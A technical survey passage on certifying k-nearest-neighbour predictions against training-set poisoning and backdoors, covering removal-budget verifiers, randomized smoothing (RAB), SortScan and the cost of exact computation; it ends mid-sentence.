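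To find the range, the verifier checks each training row against its neighbours in the other groups. If the k nearest neighbours currently misclassify the row, the verifier checks whether removals could correct the mistake. The most effective removals are of neighbours whose labels differ from the row's. Since the next neighbours then move up, the verifier considers the k + 1 nearest rows with one removed, the k + 2 nearest with two removed, and so on up to n removals. If the k nearest neighbours currently classify the row correctly, the verifier instead removes neighbours with the correct label and checks whether the row could become misclassified.

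The lower end of the range is the number of rows that k misclassifies no matter which rows are removed, and the upper end is the number that it might misclassify. Some of the rows being classified can also be the attacker's, so a sound range has to be slightly wider than the one these counts give.

Let $\underline e_k$ and $\overline e_k$ be the lower and upper bounds on the error of k. The values that cross-validation could have chosen all lie in the set

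$$\{k:\ \underline e_k\le \min_j \overline e_j\}.$$

If the lowest possible error of k exceeds the highest possible error of another candidate j, then j beats k on every clean set, and the verifier can discard k.

In the toy set with a budget of one removal, k = 1 always misclassifies two rows and might misclassify as many as six, while k = 5 always misclassifies two and might misclassify as many as nine. These ranges overlap, so both values of k remain possible choices. The upper bound for k = 5 is pessimistic because it treats each row separately, as certified accuracy does, and no single removal can cause all nine mistakes. The white points at 8, 9 and 10 are misclassified only if a white point is removed, and the black points at 12, 13 and 14 only if a black point is removed.

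Finally, the verifier checks the prediction for every k in the set. For the input at 5, k = 5 gives white after any single removal, but k = 1 gives black, so the verifier does not certify the prediction. That is correct here, but the method can also fail to certify a robust prediction. It may keep a k that the learner would not choose on any clean set, or combine a k with removals that would have led the learner to choose a different one.

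Li and colleagues compared the verifier with enumeration on two small datasets. Iris has measurements of flowers from three species, with 135 training rows and 15 test inputs. Digits has small images of handwritten digits, with 1,617 training rows and 180 test inputs. On Iris with a budget of two, enumeration took 4,770 seconds, while the verifier took one second and was 93.3% accurate. On Digits with a budget of one, enumeration took 8,032 seconds, while the verifier took one second and was 96.1% accurate. These figures fit the more detailed 2023 counts if "accuracy" means agreement with the truth, which would count declining to certify a vulnerable prediction as correct.

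### Is the prediction step more accurate than vote counting?

Li and colleagues also claim, correctly, that their verifier is more accurate than Jia and colleagues' method in the prediction step alone, where k is fixed. However, this advantage depends on the attack model.

For a fixed k, the verifier uses the deletion test from the previous section. It takes the k + n nearest rows, removes n with the current label, and checks whether that label still wins the vote.

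The vote-count formula is exact against an attacker who can replace rows, but looser against one who can only delete them. The verifier improves on it by also using the labels of the next n neighbours, which helps only because the verifier assumes the weaker attacker.

The vote-count formula and the deletion test differ most when k is small. The vote-count radius is at most about k/2, so the formula can't certify anything at budget n unless k is at least 2n. With k = 1, the formula certifies nothing, but the deletion test can still certify a prediction if the n + 1 nearest rows all have the same label. Cross-validation selects k for accuracy, not robustness, so it won't necessarily pick the very large k that the formula needs.

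The removal model doesn't cover flipped labels, but the same two steps can. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, suppose that up to n training rows from a disadvantaged group carry wrong labels because of past discrimination. They ask whether a person would have received the same decision from a corrected dataset. With q classes, correcting m of the |T| labels can produce

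$$\binom{|T|}{m}(q-1)^m$$

different datasets, so enumeration is again hopeless. The method computes the set of possible k values over all corrected datasets and then checks the prediction for each.

The method allows small changes to the person's numerical features, to test whether similar people receive the same decision. These changes make the nearest neighbours harder to determine because they alter the distances to training rows, which flipped labels do not. For each feature, the method computes the smallest and largest possible squared difference from a training row. It adds these up to get a range for the distance, then keeps every row that could be among the k nearest. Like the 2022 verifier, it returns either "certified" or "unknown".

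### Searching for a counterexample

When a verifier that can only certify robustness fails to certify a prediction, its user can't tell whether the prediction is vulnerable or the proof method is too weak. The three-stage method of Li and colleagues (2023) can also falsify robustness. It searches for a specific set of at most n training rows whose removal changes the prediction and, if it finds one, returns those rows as evidence.

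The first is a quick attempt to certify without any cross-validation. The method assumes that any candidate k could have been chosen. It checks that every candidate gives the same label y on the observed data, and that for each k, y still wins among the k + n nearest rows after losing n votes. If both conditions hold, neither direct nor indirect influence can change the prediction. The check usually takes less than a second because it works with label counts, treating all removals that take away the same number of rows of each label as one case. This is a simple use of abstract interpretation, which Drews and colleagues apply to decision-tree training.

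If the quick check fails, the method narrows the search by finding, for each candidate k, the smallest number of removals, m, that makes some label other than y win the vote. Any larger number also suffices, so the method can find m by binary search. With a budget of 180, this takes eight checks instead of 180. Any clean set that changes the prediction through this k must lack at least m of the k + n rows nearest to the input. The method can skip all other sets for this k, and if m is greater than n, it can skip that k altogether.

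In the toy set with a budget of one, k = 5 can be ruled out because changing its vote takes five removals. For k = 1, m is zero because the vote is already black and the attacker only has to get k = 1 chosen. The search therefore has to include all thirteen single-point removals, and removing 11 is a counterexample.

Li and colleagues describe cases with m = 0 as rare and say that none came up in their experiments. So every counterexample they found must have involved removing at least one row near the input, and unlike the toy example, none worked purely by changing k. Some may also have changed k, but the paper doesn't report how many. Its results therefore show that the whole procedure can be verified, but not how often attackers could exploit the tuning step.

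In the third stage, the method tests each remaining clean set by repeating the choice of k and the vote. To save time, it runs the full cross-validation only once, on the observed data, and records which rows each k misclassifies. It then updates this record for each clean set, rechecking a row only if one of its neighbours is missing and the quick check can't guarantee that the row's classification stays the same.

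The remaining rows also stay in their original groups. Cross-validation normally assigns rows to groups at random, and a new division could change k even without an attack. Predictions that pass the quick check don't depend on the division, because they are safe for every candidate k.

The method returns "falsified" if the search finds a different prediction, "certified" if it tests every remaining set without finding one, and "unknown" if time runs out first. With unlimited time, the method would be sound and complete. The search is finite because it only considers removing existing rows.

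### Results on six datasets

Li and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and let k range from 1 to a tenth of the training set's size. They poisoned each dataset by inserting up to n randomly altered copies of existing rows. They limited enumeration to two hours per test input and the other methods to half an hour.

On Iris with a budget of two, enumeration certified 14 of the 15 predictions and falsified the other, in an average of 3,086 seconds. The new method gave the same answers in an average of five seconds. The 2022 verifier certified 13 in about a second, and vote counting certified none. With a budget of three, there are about 400,000 possible clean sets, and enumeration left 14 predictions undecided. The new method certified 13, falsified one and left one undecided. Its average time rose to 120 seconds, but a single half-hour timeout adds 120 seconds to an average over 15 inputs.

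The next table gives the results at larger budgets, from 0.3% of the training set on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 2% on Iris. HAR contains smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity, and Letter contains measurements of printed capital letters. The last two columns follow from the reported undecided shares, since the earlier methods never falsify.

| Dataset | Budget | Certified | Falsified | Undecided | Seconds per input | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, vote counting |
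|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 | 73.3% | 0% |
| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 | 80.6% | 0% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 71.7% | 0% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 | 5.5% | 0% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 | 36.0% | 10.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the new method is much more accurate than the earlier ones. But it certifies almost exactly the same share of predictions as their own 2022 verifier on every dataset except Iris, which has only 15 test inputs. Nearly all the improvement comes from falsification. The older verifier left 94.5% of the Letter predictions undecided, and the new one found counterexamples for 94.4%. At these budgets, the 2022 verifier therefore already certified nearly every robust prediction, but it couldn't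 show that the others were not robust.

Vote counting does worst, partly because of k. If k is below 2n, the formula must give zero whatever the neighbours' labels are, which would explain the four zeros. On MNIST, where vote counting certified 61.9%, k must have been at least about 360. The comparison also uses the removal model, which favours the methods designed for it. Against an attacker who can alter existing rows, the vote-count certificates would still hold for that fixed k, while those of Li and colleagues might not.

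The reported certified share of 36% on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high. With k = 1 among the candidates, the quick check passes only if the nearest 151 images all belong to one class. A prediction that fails the check is almost impossible to certify by search at this budget, because there are too many clean sets to test. More than a third of the test images would therefore need 151 nearest neighbours of a single class, which seems unlikely for such varied photographs unless the candidates on this dataset started above 1. On Letter, the same condition requires 191 nearest neighbours of one letter, out of only about 730 examples of each, so the low share of 5.6% is expected.

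On Digits, HAR and MNIST, the few inputs that hit the half-hour limit account for most of the average running time. On CIFAR-10, the average was more than nine minutes even though no input timed out. The older verifier needed about a second per input on every dataset, but this probably excludes its analysis of the cross-validation, which doesn't depend on the test input and so needs to run only once. In 2022 Li and colleagues reported times of 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR-10.

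### What "undecided" means for a user

Li and colleagues suggest that a user can rely on a certified prediction and should discard a falsified one. An undecided prediction may be safe or vulnerable, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to treat it as uncertified. How worrying it is depends on the tool.

The 2023 method leaves a prediction undecided when half an hour of searching finds no counterexample among the sets most likely to contain one. A longer search might settle the question on a small dataset. On every dataset except Iris, the later search found a counterexample for most of the predictions that the 2022 verifier had left undecided. An undecided result from enumeration meant very little, and 13 of the 14 Iris predictions that it left undecided turned out to be safe.

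A falsified prediction is one that would have been different if a certain set of rows, no larger than the budget, had been missing. This isn't evidence of an attack. The user can check where those rows came from. If some of them came from a source the attacker couldn't have reached, this counterexample fails, although another set of rows might still change the prediction.

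## Smoothing the training set and computing the result exactly

The certificates so far assume a limit on how many rows an attacker changes, but not on how much each row changes. That suits an attacker who submits a few bad examples, but not one who creates a backdoor by adding the same faint pattern to many training images. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the total size of the changes, however many rows they affect. It uses randomized smoothing, with the noise added to the training set. For most models this requires training hundreds of models on noisy copies of the training set, but for kNN the effect of the noise can be calculated exactly.

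### Noise on every training row

The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training row, leaves the labels alone, trains a classifier on the noisy set and applies it to the input. Over all possible draws of the noise, each label wins with some probability. The smoothed classifier predicts the most probable label. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. If the attacker changed the features of row i by $\delta_i$, the prediction is unaffected as long as

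$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.64. If every poisoned row carries a pattern of norm 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.1 times the square root of the number of poisoned rows, so the certificate covers up to 41 rows. Halving the pattern's norm quadruples this to 164. If an attacker changes all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by the same norm, the certificate holds only when that norm is below about 0.003.

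The certificate is weak against an attacker who makes large changes to a few rows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in one training image is a change of norm 1, which exceeds 0.64. Vote-count certificates, by contrast, cover any change to a certified number of rows, but don't cover even small changes to more rows than that.

More noise increases σ but also makes the training data harder to learn from, which lowers $p_A$. Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise reduced certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. They also derive a certificate for uniform noise, in which each changed feature in each row multiplies the bound by a factor below 1. With the same standard deviation and the same two probabilities, this certificate covers a pattern that changes one feature by 0.1 on only 8 rows instead of 41.

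### Where the formula comes from

The features of a training set with n rows and d features per row can be joined into one vector, which is a point in nd-dimensional space. Adding noise turns this point into a round cloud. The attack moves the cloud's centre by a distance s, the square root of the summed squared changes to the features, without changing its shape or size.

Some region of this space contains the noisy training sets that lead to label A, and at least $p_A$ of the cloud lies inside it. The defender doesn't know the region's shape, so the proof must assume the shape for which the shift does the most damage. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies this shape. According to the lemma, the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation compares the observation's likelihoods under the two. The worst region for A therefore consists of the points that are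 most likely under the original cloud relative to the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, these are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

Only the direction of the shift now matters, and the problem has one dimension. After the shift, A's probability is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma\bigr),$$

and by the same argument the runner-up's is at most

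$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+s/\sigma\bigr).$$

The prediction holds while the lower bound for the top class exceeds the upper bound for the runner-up, and solving for s gives the certificate. In the example above, a shift of 0.6 leaves A with at least 53% and the runner-up with at most 47%. A shift of 0.65 could reverse the order.

Weber and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any larger shift, some learner has exactly these probabilities and changes its prediction. That learner is constructed for the proof and need not resemble kNN or any other learner in use. The certificate is therefore sound but not complete for a particular learner, even when the defender knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly.

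Distance is symmetric here too, so the defender can compute both probabilities from the data they have and conclude that the clean features would have given the same prediction.

### The labels stay as the attacker left them

A backdoor attack usually changes both the features and the labels of the poisoned rows, but RAB's guarantee covers only the features. Suppose an attacker adds a faint dot to ten pictures of the digit 1, labels them 7, and later submits a dotted 1 for classification. A certificate proves that the smoothed classifier would have given this dotted 1 the same label if the ten training pictures had no dots but were still labelled 7.

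If ten wrong labels are enough to turn the prediction from 1 to 7, the certificate can be valid for the answer 7. It also doesn't rule out that the dot would fool a classifier trained on clean data. Weber and colleagues state that a system with their defence can still be vulnerable to label flipping, which calls for noise on the labels instead. Their experiments exclude both failures by counting a certified prediction only if it is also correct, but a user who doesn't know the right answer can't do this.

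This gap matters a great deal for kNN. If a training image $x_i$ and a test image x carry the same pattern δ, the pattern cancels out of the distance between them:

$$\|(x_i+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|=\|x_i-x\|.$$

Adding the pattern δ to both a poisoned row and the input leaves the distance between them unchanged. The distance from the triggered input to a clean row changes by at most the norm of δ. So a pattern of norm 0.1 can alter the neighbourhood only where two rows are almost equally far from the input. Most of such an attack's harm to kNN must come from the wrong labels, which the certificate does not cover.

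### Replacing the samples with a sum

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ for a neural network, because there is no practical way to calculate it. Weber and colleagues draw 1,000 noisy versions of the training set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, train a network on each and count the votes. Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so for each network they also add noise to the test image, using a vector generated from a hash of that network's file. The vector is a fixed function of the trained network, so the proof still applies. Adding it raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80% on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

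Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the defender can conclude only with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5 and the matching bound on $p_B$, the largest radius any input can get is about 1.23.

kNN needs no samples because it does no training beyond storing the rows. The noise affects the prediction only through the n distances between the input and the noisy rows. Each squared distance, divided by σ², follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi-squared distribution. It has d degrees of freedom and depends on the row only through its original distance from the input. The noise is independent across rows, so the distances are independent too.

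The remaining task is to calculate the probability that a given label wins the vote. Weber and colleagues first round each distance to one of L levels. If two training rows have the same rounded distance, the one listed first counts as nearer. Rounding turns an integral into a finite sum, but it also changes the classifier slightly. The result is exact for kNN with rounded distances, so the defender has to use that classifier.

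In every outcome, exactly one row is the K-th nearest, and it is on exactly one level. The algorithm can therefore go through every pair of a row i and a level l, and calculate the contribution of the outcomes in which row i is K-th nearest and on level l, without counting any outcome twice. Once i and l are fixed, every other row is either ahead of row i or behind it. Rows earlier in the list are ahead if they are on level l or a nearer one, and later rows are ahead only if they are on a nearer level.

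This is where dynamic programming comes in. The algorithm takes the rows of one label and adds them one at a time. Let $a_j$ be the probability that the j-th of these rows is ahead of row i, and let $T_m(j)$ be the probability that exactly m of the first j are. Then

$$T_m(j)=a_j\,T_{m-1}(j-1)+(1-a_j)\,T_m(j-1).$$

The first term covers the case where the new row is ahead, and the second covers the case where it is behind. The algorithm does this separately for every label. Because the rows are independent, the probability of a full tally, such as two white votes and one black, is the product of the individual labels' probabilities and the probability that row i is on level l. Row i counts as a vote for its own label. Adding up the probabilities of all tallies in which a label wins, over all pairs of i and l, gives that label's exact probability.

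### A case with four rows

Suppose K = 3 and there are just two levels, near and far. Four training rows reach them with these probabilities:

| Row | Label | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | white | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | black | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | black | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Black wins only if both black rows are among the three nearest. Only two pairs of row and level make this possible.

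In one of them, row 4 is third and near, which has probability 0.2. Row 3 must be ahead of row 4, so it must also be near, which has probability 0.5. Exactly one white row must also be ahead. Counting only row 1, the probability that no white row is ahead is 0.1, and the probability that one is ahead is 0.9. Adding row 2 gives probabilities of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for none, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for one, and 0.72 for two. The contribution is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.026.

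In the other case, row 1 is third and far, with probability 0.1. Row 2 must rank behind it, so it must also be far, with probability 0.2. Rows 3 and 4 must both be near, with probability 0.1. This case contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002.

Black therefore wins with probability 0.028 and white with probability 0.972. Going through all sixteen patterns of near and far gives the same answer. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.96, so all four rows could move by 0.47 each without changing the prediction. The shortcut saves little computation here, but with 50 rows and 200 levels there would be about 10¹¹⁵ patterns to go through without it.

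### SortScan and incomplete data

The idea comes from research on databases with missing entries. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li et al., 2020) considers a training table in which some cells are empty or doubtful. Each row then has several candidate versions, and choosing one version of every row gives a complete training set, called a "possible world". With N rows and M versions of each, there are $M^N$ possible worlds. Karlaš and colleagues ask how many of them lead kNN to each prediction.

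The SortScan algorithm sorts all the candidate versions by similarity to the input and goes through them from least to most similar. For each version, it counts the worlds in which that version is the K-th nearest neighbour. This needs only the number of less similar versions of every other row, and each step of the scan changes only one of these numbers. A dynamic programme for each label then counts the ways to fill the remaining places among the K nearest neighbours.

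Their example has K = 1 and three rows with two possible versions each, which gives eight worlds. Rows 1 and 2 have label 1, and row 3 has label 0. One version of row 3 is more similar to the input than any version of the other rows, so it is the nearest neighbour in all four worlds that contain it. The other version of row 3 is more similar to the input than both versions of row 2 but only one version of row 1, so it is the nearest neighbour in two worlds. In the remaining two worlds, the nearest neighbour is the more similar version of row 1. The prediction is therefore label 0 in six worlds and label 1 in two.

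In RAB, Weber and colleagues replace SortScan's counts of versions with probabilities. A row with three of its four versions ahead contributes a factor of 3 in SortScan, while a row that is ahead with probability 0.75 contributes a factor of 0.75 in the smoothed classifier. The calculation otherwise has the same structure. Neither SortScan nor RAB's kNN algorithm allows for uncertain labels.

### How the cost grows

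With C classes, Weber and colleagues bound the running time by

$$O\bigl(K^{2+C}\cdot n^2\cdot L\cdot C\bigr).$$

There are nL pairs of a row and a level, each with up to $K^C$ tallies. Each tally requires one probability per class, and the remaining factors come from the dynamic programming. The bound is polynomial in the number of rows but exponential in the number of classes, so it looks very large for ten classes.

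This bound is loose, though. With K = 3 and ten classes, $K^C$ is 59,049, but only 220 tallies add up to three votes, and the algorithm can skip the rest. The factor n² can also be reduced to n, because for a fixed label and level, one pass through the training list produces the counts for every possible row i, and a program can store them. With both changes, the running time depends mainly on K, since the number of tallies still grows quickly with K. A neighbourhood of 5,000, as in the vote-count experiments, would be infeasible with ten classes.

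For K = 1 there are no tallies, and a label's probability is the sum, over its rows and all levels, of the probability that the row is on that level and every other row is behind it. Weber and colleagues note that this computation takes time linear in the number of rows. In the four-row case, black wins only if both white rows are far and at least one black row is near, so black's probability is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012.

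### An exact radius without noise

kNN can also be certified against small changes to many rows without smoothing. For two labels, Karlaš and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that checks, without using probabilities, whether all possible worlds lead to the same prediction. It tests a single extreme world, in which every row with the rival label takes the version most similar to the test point and every other row takes its least similar version. The test is sound and complete, because the rival label can win in some possible world only if it wins in this one.

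The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can move every training point by up to ε. With K = 5 and two colours, the colour whose third-nearest point is closer to the input wins. In the thirteen-point set from the first section, with the input at 5, the third-nearest white point is at distance 3 and the third-nearest black point is at distance 6. The attacker can't reverse this order with ε below 1.5, so the true radius is 1.5.

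It is also possible to find the true radius for a total budget like RAB's. The attacker picks a distance t, pulls the three nearest black points to within t, and pushes all but the two nearest white ones beyond it. For t between 4 and 5, the sum of the squared movements is

$$(5-t)^2+(6-t)^2+2(t-3)^2+2(t-4)^2.$$

The sum is smallest at t ≈ 4.17, where it is about 6.83. The true radius of plain kNN is therefore the square root of 6.83, about 2.61.

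A defender who only wants a certificate for kNN with two labels therefore doesn't need noise. Smoothing produces a different classifier, in which rows just outside the K nearest also have some influence because noise could have brought them in. One or two wrong labels near the input may then do less harm, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

### Results on emails and images

Weber and colleagues tested the smoothed kNN classifier, with K = 3 and 200 levels, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Spambase, a dataset of how often certain words occur in 4,601 emails. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on the other two datasets. They tried three backdoor patterns, each of norm 0.1: a change to one pixel, a change to four pixels, and a fixed random pattern blended into the whole input. The table gives the range over the three patterns.

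| Dataset | Plain kNN, benign inputs | Smoothed kNN, benign inputs | Smoothed kNN, successful attacks | Of which certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 98.7% | 98.4% | 50.0–58.3% | 33.3–41.7% |
| MNIST | 83.2% | 77.3% | 7.9–8.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.6–1.8% |

All four columns are shares of correct predictions, but the last two cover only triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded against plain kNN, so plain kNN scores zero on them by construction. This makes the test harder than usual, and the figures aren't comparable with the certified accuracy in earlier sections, which covers the whole test set. The figures are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the attacks on kNN succeeded. Failing on most of these inputs would be a minor problem if the attacks succeeded on 1% of inputs, but a serious one if they succeeded on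 half.

On Spambase, smoothing gave the right answer for at least half of these inputs and barely reduced accuracy on benign ones. Three existing defences that try to find and remove poisoned rows got at most 9.6% right. These defences were designed for neural networks and look for anomalies in a network's internal features, which kNN doesn't have. Weber and colleagues had to give them kNN's output instead, so the comparison is not very informative.

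Weber and colleagues used only 1% of Spambase (about 46 emails) and 0.1% of the training images in MNIST (about 60) and CIFAR-10 (about 50) for training. The paper gives these percentages in a sentence about fine-tuning models, but Spambase appears only in the kNN experiments, so its figure must apply to kNN. An accuracy of 98.7% is remarkably high for a vote among the three nearest of about 46 emails, and the paper doesn't explain it.

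The number of test inputs behind the Spambase figures may also be small. The three certified shares of 36.4%, 33.3% and 41.7% match 4 out of 11, 4 out of 12 and 5 out of 12. The corresponding shares of correct predictions match 6 out of 11, 6 out of 12 and 7 out of 12. Multiples of these counts would fit equally well, and another defence scored 2.4%, which is impossible with only a dozen inputs. Still, differences of a few percentage points between the patterns probably mean nothing.

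The share of the vote needed for a certificate depends on the number of poisoned rows, which the paper doesn't give for kNN. A certificate would require only 58% of the vote between the two labels if one of the 46 emails carried the pattern, and 91% if all of them did. Since the pattern has little effect on kNN, the correct answers on successful attacks mostly show that smoothing can help against a few wrong labels, which is useful but isn't what the certificate proves.

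On images, kNN's certified shares are close to zero. Neural networks with the same kind of smoothing reached 23–24% on MNIST and 24–25% on CIFAR-10, again counting only attacks that succeed against the undefended network. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference to kNN being too simple for raw pixels, and 50 or 60 images are also very few for ten classes. Features from a pre-trained model would probably improve accuracy, as they did for vote counting, but the noise and therefore the certified radius would then apply to the features. A faint pattern in the pixels can cause a much larger change in the features, so the defender would have to bound that change separately.

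### Adding row counts, labels and the test input

RAB limits the total change to the features, and it adds the same noise to every row even if the attacker can reach only a few. Rose and Oprea's framework removes several of these restrictions by using the four separate budgets described in the first section. Its budget for the test input also strengthens the guarantee, because a triggered input must now get the label that the clean input would have got from clean training data. The comparison no longer leaves the trigger on the test input.

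The defender first draws a random sample of k training rows, called a bag, and then adds noise to their features and, if needed, to their labels and to the test input. The distribution of the noisy training set is then a mixture with one component for every possible bag, rather than a single Gaussian, so comparing likelihoods as in the Neyman–Pearson argument becomes impractical.

Rose and Oprea instead use f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. They calculate how much an attack within the limits can change the distribution of noisy training sets, then check whether any change of that size could reverse the vote. The simplest f-divergence is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an attack changes the distribution by at most τ in total variation, the winning label's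 probability $p_A$ falls by at most τ and the runner-up's probability $p_B$ rises by at most τ, so the prediction is safe if $p_A-p_B>2\tau$.

What makes the mixture manageable is that a bag's contribution depends only on how many poisoned rows it contains. Suppose m of n training rows are poisoned, each by a pattern of norm at most ε, and the labels and the test input are clean. With rows drawn with replacement, the number of poisoned rows in a bag follows a binomial distribution, and s such rows shift the cloud by at most $\epsilon\sqrt s$. Averaging over s gives

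$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{k}{s}\Bigl(\frac mn\Bigr)^{s}\Bigl(1-\frac mn\Bigr)^{k-s}\Bigl(2\,\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\Bigr)-1\Bigr).$$

With 2% of the rows poisoned, bags of 100, and ε and σ both equal to 1, τ is about 0.46, so the winning label needs a lead of about 0.92, for example 96% against 4%. Neither the noise nor the bags would be enough alone. Without the noise, the proof has to treat every bag with a poisoned row as lost, which is 87% of bags. The required lead would then be 1.73, which is impossible. Without the bags, all the poisoned rows count at once. On MNIST-17, which has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, 2% is 260 rows, and they shift the noise distribution by 16 standard deviations.

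The experiments support this. Against backdoor attacks on MNIST-17 with patterns of norm 1, RAB certified nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The new method still had a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% were poisoned. It used hockey-stick divergences, which belong to the same family as total variation but are sharper. They also reproduce RAB's certificate under RAB's attack model.

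The advantage nearly disappears if the attacker can make larger changes. On MNIST, the certificates were much better than those from bags alone when the attacker could change each row by 1, but hardly better when the attacker could change it by 2. Adding noise to the labels improved the results only on the two datasets with two classes. Rose and Oprea suggest that this is because the label is the only guidance the learner gets about the task, so randomizing it is especially harmful.

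Unlike the kNN algorithm, the framework estimates the vote by sampling. Its experiments used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Rose and Oprea suggest that future work could avoid this computation by using exact formulas for particular learners, like the one for kNN. Such a formula for kNN also seems possible if the defender keeps each row independently with a fixed probability, which the framework also allows, instead of drawing a bag of fixed size. A row left out of the sample behaves like a row on an extra, farthest level, so the dynamic programme would run as before except for the rare samples with fewer than K rows.

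## What certification costs: constant-time checks and dynamic programming

To certify a nearest-neighbour prediction, a program has to find the neighbours, work out the vote (or, with smoothing, the distribution of the noisy vote), and check the result against the attacker's budget. Finding the neighbours of one MNIST image means comparing it with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, which takes about 47 million subtractions. Li and colleagues say that this may take less than a minute. Every nearest-neighbour prediction requires this search, so any extra computation for certification comes from the other two steps.

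Certifying a kNN prediction by vote counting adds almost no computation. kNN already counts the k labels to predict, and the vote-margin theorem of Jia and colleagues uses only the two largest counts and the tie rule. One subtraction and one division then give the certified radius, so this step takes constant time regardless of k or the size of the training set. The sharper test for deletion takes a little more computation because it examines as many extra rows as the attacker is allowed to delete.

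### The dynamic program in numbers

Smoothing with Gaussian noise takes much more computation, because any training row might be among the nearest neighbours. For K neighbours, C classes, n rows and L distance levels, Weber and colleagues bound the running time of their dynamic program by a constant multiple of $K^{2+C}n^2LC$. They used K = 3 and L = 200. The table shows the bound for two of their experiments and for the full MNIST training set, with the corresponding time at a billion steps per second.

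| Training set | Rows | Classes | Steps in the bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, as tested | 46 | 2 | 7 × 10⁷ | 0.07 seconds |
| MNIST, as tested | 60 | 10 | 4 × 10¹² | about an hour |
| MNIST, complete | 60,000 | 10 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 121 years |

Weber and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds per input, far less than expected from the bound for ten classes, because the bound overstates the work. With 60 rows, 200 levels, 220 possible tallies of three votes and ten labels per tally, the program multiplies about 26 million probabilities, which could plausibly take 2.5 seconds.

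The time per image with the full training set is harder to estimate. It would be about 42 minutes if the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, or 29 days if it grows with the square, as in the bound. The program would also need 12 million values of the noncentral chi-squared distribution for each image, one for each row at each level.

The defender can avoid the exponential dependence on the number of classes by accepting a slightly looser bound. Certifying a label requires only a lower bound on its probability of winning, such as the probability that it gets more than half of the K votes. This calculation can treat all other labels as one, so it takes only as much computation as a two-class problem. With K = 3, the bound leaves out only the cases in which three different labels get one vote each and the tie rule picks the label being certified.

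Karlaš and colleagues give a better bound for SortScan, the algorithm for incomplete data on which the dynamic program is based. For N rows with M versions each, counting the worlds that lead to each prediction takes on the order of

$$NM\bigl(\log(NM)+K^2\log N\bigr)$$

steps, if the number of classes is constant. (Their introduction has K instead of K².) With 60,000 rows, 200 versions and K = 3, that is about two billion steps, ignoring constant factors. With two classes, checking whether every world gives the same prediction takes only about NM steps, or 12 million.

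### What the 2.5 seconds were compared with

Weber and colleagues report that the exact kNN algorithm was two to three times faster than their sampling method on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. However, the sampling method used 1,000 neural networks, not kNN. Its implied times are about 5 to 7.5 seconds on MNIST and 15 to 17.5 seconds on CIFAR-10. That is at most 18 milliseconds per network, so the times probably leave out training, which the defender does only once for all test inputs.

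The networks also had much higher certified accuracy than kNN on both image datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that a defender can get the same certificates faster by switching to kNN.

A fairer comparison would use sampling for kNN too. A noisy copy of the training set affects the vote only through its rows' distances from the input, so a program could draw those distances directly from their known distributions. With 60 rows, 1,000 noisy votes would take 60,000 draws, while the exact method takes 26 million multiplications, so sampling is probably faster for kNN.

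The exact method avoids sampling error. With σ = 0.5, going from 1,000 samples to a million would raise the largest radius that sampling can certify only from 1.23 to about 2.17. The exact method has no such limit, and Weber and colleagues credit this for kNN's certified accuracy at larger radii.

### Noise on the labels changes nothing

Gaussian noise is expensive because it changes which rows are neighbours. Noise on the labels leaves the neighbours alone. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label independently with probability q, and certify the label that wins most often. If the winner has probability p, their general bound covers r flipped labels as long as

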